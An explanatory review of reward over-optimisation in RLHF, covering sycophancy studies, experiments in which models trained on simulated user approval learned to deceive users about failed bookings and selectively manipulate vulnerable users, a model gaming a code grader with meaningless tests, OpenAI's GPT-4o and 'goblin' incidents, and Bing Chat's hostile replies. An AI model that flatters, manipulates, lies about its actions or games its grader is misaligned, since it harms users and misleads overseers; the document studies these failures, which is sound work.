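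*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model during policy training instead of between rounds. In its example, a reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores, and the policy kept apologising, which raised its reward, until training collapsed. The proposed reward model adapts to the policy's hidden states, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. In support, the paper compares hidden states from eight over-optimised replies and eight normal ones. The sample is small, and the comparison concerns detecting over-optimisation more than preventing it.

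### What KL divergence can and cannot compare

A policy's KL divergence from its starting point doesn't reveal whether it has passed its peak. The clearest evidence comes from Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, who replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's replies are. In the basic form of this objective, the best policy is

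π(y) = e^(r(y)/α) / Z

where α sets the size of the bonus. This is the earlier formula for the best policy without π₀. Two replies with the same score become equally likely, even if the starting policy would almost never have written one of them. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away and so pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus has no such effect.

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and adjusted the entropy bonus for the length of each reply. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the KL penalty worked well, models of all three sizes over-optimised with the entropy bonus. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models were stable, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised with every bonus they tried, even at half that rate.

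At similar KL divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely and the other two did not. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that a safe KL budget depends on the model. They ran each configuration only once, so the odd pattern across sizes could be partly due to chance, but the 2.8-billion model's failures were large and consistent.

The entropy bonus didn't account for the successful runs either, since the smallest model did about as well without it at the lower learning rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised when the size of each update was very tightly limited. PPO's limit on updates evidently isn't enough by itself, though Gao and colleagues had thought it might reduce over-optimisation.

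Researchers also need to check what a reported KL figure measures. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50 to 33 per cent between training steps 15 and 45, while proxy reward rose and the logged KL divergence reached only about 0.007 nats. If that figure covered whole replies to the held-out questions, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy from the starting policy to about 6 percentage points. Sampling error aside, the figure must therefore measure something else. The software may have averaged KL divergence over tokens, in which case the total for a 300-token reply would be about 2 nats, enough to allow a fall of this size.

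Figures from different runs are therefore comparable only if the runs use the same method, model and way of calculating KL divergence. To compare two chatbots, researchers would need to measure gold reward for both and find out whether each is before or past its peak.

Tests of runaway behaviour would also need to measure gold reward over whole conversations. The experiments on direct training, comparison data, generative judges, ensembles, iterated RLHF and entropy bonuses all scored single replies. The counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues found that scores for whole conversations rose and then fell, but those scores don't separate early turns from late ones.

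## Experiments that train models on user approval

To find out whether a model becomes flattering, manipulative or unsafe, researchers have to optimise it for people's approval and look for those behaviours directly, because they can't infer them from a fall in average gold reward. Most of the experiments below used single replies or two-turn conversations.

### What people approve of

Training on approval works well only if people approve of the replies that help them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this for personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models sided with the poster on 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They endorsed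 harmful conduct, such as forging a signature, 47 per cent of the time. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher.

The study's best-known figure is that models endorse users 49 per cent more often than people do. This appears to be an average of differences in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase over zero is undefined. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side, and on the advice questions the median model took a side in only about 885 of 3,027 replies.

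Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version endorsed the user's actions and the other disapproved. People who talked to the endorsing version were afterwards more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They still rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again.

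Participants gave these ratings after the whole conversation, so scoring whole conversations instead of single replies would not have removed the incentive to flatter if users did the scoring. But the study had no neutral chatbot, so part of the preference may have been a dislike of criticism. It also trained no model, so it shows which behaviour user approval would reward, but not what a model would learn from that reward.

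There is also some evidence from ordinary use. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that users at first gave good ratings even to conversations that undermined their judgement.

### A small bias in the comparisons

The comparisons that developers collect from paid raters contain a similar but modest bias. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed the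 probability that a reply was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Strong optimisation can greatly amplify a bias of that size. Suppose a reward model learns that an agreeable reply beats an otherwise equal one 56 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeable reply scores 0.24 points higher. If the starting policy writes both equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β writes the agreeable one 56 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 92 per cent at β = 0.1.

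This bias is stronger in some datasets than in others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports an analysis of three sets of comparisons, including Anthropic's and Chatbot Arena's. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Raters who reward agreement when the user is right aren't teaching flattery, but a reward model could still learn the simpler rule that agreement is good and apply it when the user is wrong.

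### More RLHF, with mixed results

An early study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) by Perez, Ringer and colleagues, found that the number of RLHF steps had little effect on sycophancy. Each test was a single prompt. In the sycophancy tests, a user described their background and opinions, then asked a question on politics, philosophy or AI research. Larger models repeated the user's view more often, and models with no RLHF were already sycophantic. More RLHF did make models express stronger views on gun rights and immigration, and a stronger wish to avoid being shut down.

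Sharma and colleagues also varied optimisation strength, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling against the preference model (a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. As optimisation got stronger, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The researchers suggest this happened because the preference model also rewarded other qualities, some of which work against sycophancy.

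They then built a less sycophantic scorer from the same preference model by placing a dialogue in front of each reply in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Best-of-n produced less truthful replies with the ordinary scorer than with this one. The selection method was the same, so the difference came from the reward.

In one test of finished chatbots, the researchers had the user question a correct answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. This failure occurred at the second turn, but the researchers did not repeat the challenge over a longer conversation or compare versions of Claude with different amounts of training.

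RLHF can also make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF in limited time. People accepted wrong answers more often from the RLHF-trained model, although its answers were no more likely to be correct. This fits the weak form of Goodhart's law. The study compared only two stages of training, so it did not track how the effect changed as training progressed, and people judged individual answers rather than whole chat sessions.

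### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment. It tests what happens when a developer trains a model on user ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chatbot. Developers get this feedback free, and OpenAI relied on it too heavily in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. The researchers simulated the users with language models, partly because exposing real people to harmful advice would have been unethical.

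They built four environments:

- In therapy-talk, a user wants to do something harmful, such as return to heroin or steal, and approves of replies that encourage it.
- In booking-assistance, a user asks for a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- In action-advice, a user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skip essential medication. A simulator decides whether they go ahead, and those who do enjoy it and tend to give higher ratings afterwards.
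- In political-questions, a user hints at a political position and asks for the model's opinion.

Conversations lasted one turn in the first and last environments and two turns in the others.

Most experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot with safety training. In each round, the model talked to a new set of users, and a second model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They trained the model on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes good examples more probable and bad ones less probable without needing pairs of replies to the same prompt. They repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

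This method uses the simulated users' ratings directly as the proxy reward, without a separate reward model that could predict what users want incorrectly. The fault is therefore in what the simulated users approved of.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The trained model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before a food critic's visit was a great idea. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip the drug that prevents organ rejection. Average ratings rose in all four environments:

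| Environment | Rating before training | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking-assistance | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action-advice | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political-questions | 6.76 | 9.62 |

Booking-assistance also tested whether the model would follow instructions. In one example, the tool's error message included an instruction not to provide false information, but the trained model still said it had reserved a table. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it had learned to ignore an instruction they could not see.

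Training in one environment sometimes affected behaviour in another. The model trained only on action-advice also lied about bookings, and its average rating in booking-assistance was 7.68. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour, so the problem wasn't limited to Llama or small models.

Williams and colleagues varied optimisation strength, measured in rounds of training, and found that harm grew with it. They counted harmful behaviours instead of measuring gold reward, so their results can't show whether the model first became more useful and then got worse. If it did improve at first, the improvement can't have lasted long.

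### Learning which users to manipulate

Few real users would approve of encouragement to take heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated therapy-talk with a mixed population in which 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful replies and the rest (98 per cent) preferred honest advice. The model received a short file on each user, which described manipulable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

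The model learned to treat the two groups differently. The researchers wrote two almost identical files for a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the file described him as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the model suggested working together to find what triggered it. When it described him as easily influenced by the chatbot, the model told him that his staff were weak and that he should yell at them more.

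The simulated users' average ratings show why a developer might miss this:

| Training | Rating from manipulable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| All users manipulable | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| 2 per cent manipulable | 6.50 | 7.14 |

With 2 per cent of users manipulable, the average rating across all users rose from about 6.7 to 7.1. Nearly nine-tenths of that rise came from the other users, who had received better replies. A developer watching the average would see a modest and mostly genuine improvement.

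Keeping only the conversations with extreme ratings can give a small group of users a large influence on training. If 2 per cent of users are manipulable, and all their conversations fall in the best-rated sixteenth that a developer keeps, those users supply about a third of the good examples.

In follow-up experiments, half the users were manipulable, but their files no longer described them as gullible. The files differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for manipulable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the original files. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

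In another version, both kinds of user opened with the same message, so the model could tell them apart only from their second message. It still learned to manipulate, though it often misjudged users. In this version and a similar one with only subtle differences between opening messages, about 75 per cent of conversations with manipulable users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of conversations with other users.

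This suggests a way for a fault to appear late in a conversation. A model trained on such users does best by behaving well until it has enough evidence that the user will reward something else. The ratings in the last table allow a rough calculation. The model trained only on manipulable users earned 4.31 points more from them than the untrained model did, and 5.37 points less from everyone else. If g is the probability that a user is manipulable, harmful replies gain on average

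4.31g − 5.37(1 − g)

which is positive when g is above about 55 per cent. Suppose g starts at 2 per cent, and the user keeps sending messages that are three times as likely to come from a manipulable user as from anyone else. After three such messages g is 36 per cent, and honest advice still earns more. After four it is 62 per cent, and harmful advice does.

The bad reply's lead over the acceptable one, d(h) in the earlier notation, has grown because the conversation now contains more information about the user. The reward has not become less accurate. But the factor of three is invented, and nobody has tested whether a trained model behaves this way beyond the second turn.

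### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total.

The second approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harmfulness, and using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

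With filtering, the model in the booking-assistance task stopped falsely claiming that it had made bookings, but it learned a different harmful behaviour, which was to talk users out of booking. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles could be tiring and that a short film might be a better start. Such replies avoided mentioning the error as effectively as a lie would have, and they usually passed the filter.

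Filtering failed differently in therapy-talk, where the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the model's average output, but the trained model still became harmful. The researchers conclude that a model can learn harmful behaviour from borderline examples that a judge rates as acceptable. Stricter filtering would have the same problem if training kept pushing the model just past what the filter allowed.

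Standard tests also failed to detect much of the harm. One test measures how much a user's hints change the accuracy of a model's factual answers, with higher scores indicating more sycophancy. The untrained model scored 0.14. The model trained with 2 per cent manipulable users scored 0.13, because the test contained none of the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour. A model whose training included safety data scored 0.06, so it looked much safer than the original, but it still gave harmful advice in therapy-talk.

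Benchmark scores did rise when the harm was less selective, reaching 0.21 after training on therapy-talk with only manipulable users and 0.23 after training on political-questions. To detect more selective harm, a developer would have needed to test the model on users like those it had learned to exploit. Cues that emerge only during a conversation would be even harder to find with single prompts.

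### What the simulations leave uncertain

Most of these results come from conversations of one or two turns. In exploratory runs, Williams and colleagues optimised over conversations of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. Training was unstable at that length, and they attribute the null result to their method rather than concluding that longer conversations are safe. The result is still relevant, because whether training on longer conversations increases harm is the most important question for runaway behaviour.

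The simulated world was also unusually favourable to manipulation. The booking tool always failed, and users who did something harmful always had a good experience. The researchers use the environments to show that such behaviour can emerge, and don't claim to estimate how common it would be in a real product.

These experiments show that training on user approval can cause harmful behaviour. The same starting model became harmful when users approved of harmful responses, and when only some users did, it became harmful mainly towards them. This is stronger evidence than finding flattery in a finished chatbot whose training nobody outside the company can examine.

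### Whether flattery begins with preference training

Sycophancy in ordinary chatbots may have another source. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it at successive stages of training in three models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. They used three tests. In the first, the only one with several turns, users objected to correct answers with increasingly forceful arguments. In the second, a version of the test by Perez and colleagues, users stated their own opinion before asking for the model's. The third measured flattery in personal advice.

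The table gives sycophancy scores, in per cent, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training with direct preference optimisation or a variant of it.

| Test | Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Objections | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Objections | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8 | 91.8 |
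| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 7B | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the multi-turn test, it made two of the three models less likely to give in. Yang and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. This fits the earlier finding by Perez and colleagues that models were sycophantic before any RLHF.

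The conclusion is reasonable for these models, but a small rise near the top of a percentage scale can be a substantial change. When Tülu's opinion score rose from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent, the share of replies that did not side with the user fell by almost half. The study also compared stages of training without varying how strongly each stage optimised. None of the three models' preference stages used reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, so the results can't rule out that heavy optimisation of that kind would make models side with users more often.

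It also doesn't follow that training on user approval is harmless. Later training can amplify a fault already present after fine-tuning, as the formula by Shapira and colleagues for the change in sycophancy implies. Williams and colleagues started with a model that behaved well almost everywhere except in some action-advice conversations, and training on approval alone made it dangerous within a few rounds.

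After preference training, OLMo's developers added a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The opinion score then rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent, about five times the increase from preference training. If the rewards in that stage all came from checking answers, a model can become much more sycophantic during reinforcement learning without any learned reward for approval.

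## Two faulty reward signals in ChatGPT

Training on simulated users' approval can make a model harmful, but outsiders rarely learn which rewards a company used to train a commercial chatbot. OpenAI has published two accounts that trace odd behaviour in ChatGPT to a reward. The first case, from 2025, involved flattery, and the second, from 2026, involved goblins.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

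On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention a user who jokingly asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential. According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

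On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement published that week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the longer post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to training separately, then combine them in one model. The GPT‑4o update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

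OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It called this an "early assessment" and suggested that each change might have contributed.

Changes that look harmless individually can have this effect when combined. Suppose a careful reply scores 1 point higher in total reward than an agreeable one, and each of three changes to training reduces that lead by 0.4 points. With equal starting odds and a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the best policy writes the agreeable reply 0.2 per cent of the time after any one change, 12 per cent after two and 88 per cent after all three. A developer who tested each change alone would see 0.2 per cent every time, with no sign of the rise to 88 per cent.

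Others have been less cautious than OpenAI about the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with newspaper colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, write that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert presents the update as over-optimisation in which the feedback signal overpowered the primary rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to move.

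*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that adding up several rewards with fixed weights can steer training towards the easier ones, even when every reward is meaningful. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and user approval 0.2. If one reply scores 0.1 higher on accuracy and another scores 0.6 higher on approval, the first gains 0.08 from accuracy and the second gains 0.12 from approval. The second reply therefore gets the higher total, despite approval's much smaller weight. A reward can thus have more influence on training than its weight suggests.

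The new signal is unlikely to explain all of the flattery, though. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Earlier versions may also have learned from thumbs ratings in some form, since OpenAI described such ratings as part of how it normally trains its models. The rollback does not isolate the cause either, because it reversed every change at once.

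### Why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

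A test can't detect over-optimisation if it relies on the proxy reward used in training. OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and thumbs ratings had also become part of the reward. Good ratings in the test therefore partly confirmed that training had raised those ratings as intended.

OpenAI reports that the model "felt" slightly off to some expert testers, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Whichever account is right, the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and relied on users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

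OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may not help much, because users returned more often to the flattering version, and daily return is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. Participants in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues still preferred, after eight turns, the chatbot that endorsed them.

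In its first statement, OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". The remark concerned which feedback to train on, and the company published no rates of sycophancy by conversation turn. The reply about the cereal cafe answered a single question, so at least some of the flattery occurred without a long conversation.

The post-mortem's remark about memory is more relevant to behaviour that develops over time. ChatGPT can carry details about a user into later conversations. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly. The models trained by Williams and colleagues used a short file on each user to decide whom to manipulate, and stored memories could serve the same purpose. If they do, a model could behave at the first turn of a new chat as though it were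 deep into an old one, and researchers who only counted turns would miss the effect.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

The second case began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the search. According to *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI gives no starting rates, and it did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

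The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that the words were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt telling the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor. This personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT's replies.

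This concentration made a general internet trend an unlikely cause, but it didn't yet show that the reward was responsible. A prompt that asks for playful language might lead the model to mention goblins without any training to do so, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the pattern.

### How the audit compared replies

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine replies the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither word, and checked which group each reward signal scored higher.

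Comparing replies to the same task matters because some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. Suppose the model writes ten replies to a request for a fantasy story, nine of them with goblins, and ten replies to a tax question, one of them with a goblin. Every story scores 0.9 and every tax reply 0.5. Across all twenty replies, those with goblins average 0.86 and the others 0.54, so the reward seems to favour goblins strongly, even though replies with and without goblins score the same within each task.

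In the real audit, a difference remained between replies to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to replies that mentioned creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Few outsiders could have made this check, since it requires the training replies and their scores. The result is better evidence about a reward than anything OpenAI published on GPT-4o.

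The 76.2 per cent is a share of datasets, though, and OpenAI does not report how large the advantage was. A small one could be enough. Under the formula for the best policy, a reply's odds are multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is its lead in reward. A 175 per cent rise means 2.75 times as many mentions, and for a rare word this requires a lead about equal to β, or 0.1 points at a β of 0.1. (The comparison only gives a sense of scale, since the 175 per cent describes use of the released product and not the effect of this one reward.)

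The audit also can't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or the style around it, since replies with goblins may have been more playful throughout. OpenAI could test this by replacing the creature in each reply with something plain and scoring the reply again, but it reports no such test. If the score hardly changed, the goblins would be a by-product of a style that OpenAI had meant to reward.

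### Spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without that prompt as in replies with it.

The formula for the best policy doesn't predict this, because it treats every prompt separately, so rewarding a behaviour on one group of prompts wouldn't change behaviour on the rest. In real training, all prompts share the same weights, so a habit learned on one prompt can appear on another. If training included few long conversations, the model's behaviour late in a long chat also depends on what it learned from shorter ones.

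Reused outputs probably spread the habit further. Developers often use replies that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A later model can pick up the habit from such examples even if the original reward is no longer in use.

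After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's replies. But GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality, used them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Removing the personality's prompt took away a trigger, but the tendency remained in the training data and passed to the next model.

Independent experiments confirm that such a habit can spread beyond the prompt used in training, but that it doesn't always do so. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on replies that mentioned goblins, using the same system prompt throughout training. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of replies with the training prompt and 39 per cent with other prompts, and the other model did so in 60 and 51 per cent. When the training prompt described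 a playful mentor, the gap between the training prompt and the others was about 62 percentage points, so the habit stayed almost entirely with its prompt.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how closely a prompt's persona resembles the model's default one. Across four behaviours and 15 training prompts, habits tended to spread more widely when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default. The correlation between distance from the default and confinement to the training prompt was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. A nerdy mentor seems far from a default assistant, so OpenAI's goblin habit spread more than these results would suggest. However, Zhao and colleagues taught the habits by imitation rather than reward, and used much smaller models. They also varied only the system prompt, and leave open whether the pattern holds when the context builds up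 over several turns.

To fix the problem, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI relied on an instruction in the prompt for Codex instead. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction appeared twice and banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained after both changes, and even if such a model didn't mention goblins, it would be unclear which change had worked.

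An occasional mention of a goblin is also much milder than runaway behaviour. One mention might make the next more likely, as "Okay" openings could in the counselling chatbot, but OpenAI did not report whether mentions increased during a conversation.

### A badly chosen reward or too much optimisation

One could object that neither case involves over-optimisation. Users' thumbs ratings partly reward flattery and seem to have been given too much weight, while the Nerdy reward scored creature words too highly. Both are faults in the choice or design of the reward, and OpenAI responded to the goblins by removing the Nerdy reward, not by training for fewer steps.

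Theory supports part of this objection. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation can amplify a bias towards sycophancy but can't create one, so the bias must come from the reward. But amplification can determine whether anyone notices the bias, as in the earlier two-reply example.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) puts the two faults into one formula. It splits the reward for a reply into a true part q and a spurious part s:

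r = αq + (1 − α)s

α, between 0 and 1, is how well the reward matches the true goal. Suppose α is 0.8, and an agreeable reply is 0.2 points worse than a careful one on q but 1 point better on s. The agreeable reply's total reward is then 0.04 points higher. Training multiplies its odds against the careful reply by 1.04 at β = 1, by 1.5 at β = 0.1 and by 55 at β = 0.01. The reward has the same fault in all three cases, but only the policy trained at β = 0.01 would be obviously wrong.

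An experiment outside chat shows the two faults combined. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses "misweighting" for a proxy that measures the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. In an Atari game, the true reward favoured surviving long and moving smoothly, but the proxy penalised jerky movement too little. With the proxy's weights unchanged, true reward at first rose with more training, then fell.

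Misweighting doesn't always do damage. Pan and colleagues tried four misweighted rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and the Atari game. In their main comparison of smaller and larger models, only one of the four led to a drop in true reward.

Limiting optimisation can also suppress bad behaviour without fixing the faulty reward. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on programming problems with a grader that accepted a wrong program if the model also wrote a meaningless test for it. Without a KL penalty, the model cheated in about half of its replies, and in 54 per cent even when the prompt forbade cheating. An ordinary KL penalty eliminated cheating but also most of the gain in accuracy. A penalty applied only to replies under the default prompt cut cheating to at most 0.2 per cent and kept most of the gain, though accuracy varied considerably between runs. Zhao and colleagues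 did not use a learned reward model, and they evaluated only single replies.

The LessWrong essay *the goblins are the paperclips* likens the goblins to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues one narrow goal until it causes a catastrophe. The comparison fits in that training produced a shortcut to a high score, but OpenAI's figures show a word becoming more common and don't suggest that the model was pursuing goblins as a goal.

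A reward that favours flattery or goblins needs correcting however long training lasts, as the objection says. But a bad reward and too much optimisation are not rival explanations, because the harm can depend on both. To find out how much each contributed, OpenAI would have to train with the same rewards at several optimisation strengths and measure gold reward for each. A shorter run would have been better than none if gold reward rose before it fell, but no amount of training on that reward would be worthwhile if gold reward fell from the start.

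OpenAI has published no such curve for either case, and no KL divergences. For GPT-4o, the shape of the curve would also depend on the gold standard chosen. The A/B test suggests that the update was an improvement by users' immediate preferences, but it was probably a step backwards for their longer-term interests. The goblin investigation comes a little closer to providing a curve, because OpenAI tracked the words during training and saw them become more common. But it published no measure of whether the replies were otherwise getting better or worse over that period.

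## Bing Chat in 2023

OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's goblins to a reward because it had the training records. People first proposed over-optimisation as an explanation for the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat, but no such records are public for that chatbot. The evidence is mainly screenshots, a company blog post, tweets and press reports, which leave it unclear whether Bing Chat was trained against a reward model.

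### Hostile, repetitive and possessive replies

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers in early February 2023. The chatbot, known during development as Sydney, could search the web and use the results in its replies. Within days, testers were posting screenshots of hostile conversations. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected some of these conversations in a LessWrong post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), and judged them worse than anything users had elicited from ChatGPT.

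In one exchange, a user asked where the new Avatar film was showing nearby. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and concluded, "You have not been a good user." Stratechery, a technology newsletter, cited this exchange as a sign of the chatbot's "at-times combative personality". Another user had published the chatbot's confidential instructions on Twitter. The chatbot later called him a potential threat for doing so and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you."

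The best-known possessive replies come from a long conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times. Roose asked the chatbot to describe the darkest fantasies of its "shadow self", and it did. It later said it loved him, urged him to leave his wife, and kept returning to the subject when he tried to change it.

In many replies, the chatbot also repeated itself in an unusual way, writing a string of short sentences that began with the same words and differed only slightly at the end. It described its instructions as "confidential and permanent" even when nobody had asked whether they could change.

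Hubinger couldn't be certain that every example was real, but he included only those with screenshots and thought their shared quirks would be hard for a person to fake. The collection can't show how common the behaviour was, since people post their strangest conversations. One tester who had used the chatbot for about a week, mostly for searches and friendly conversation, had seen it become defensive only once.

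The insistence on the wrong year and the declarations of love both continued despite the user's objections, so they count as runaway behaviour. But short conversations could also go wrong. The Avatar argument began with a simple question about cinema times, and another tester, who had held only about four conversations, reported that the chatbot became suspicious when asked about ASCII art. Web search could also add provocative material to the input at any point, including articles about the chatbot's own misconduct.

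### Microsoft's explanation and the turn limits

Microsoft responded on 15 February with *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about its first week of testing. The post reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or give replies that were "not necessarily helpful or in line with our designed tone". Microsoft's explanation was that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Microsoft believed that the mirroring took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it.

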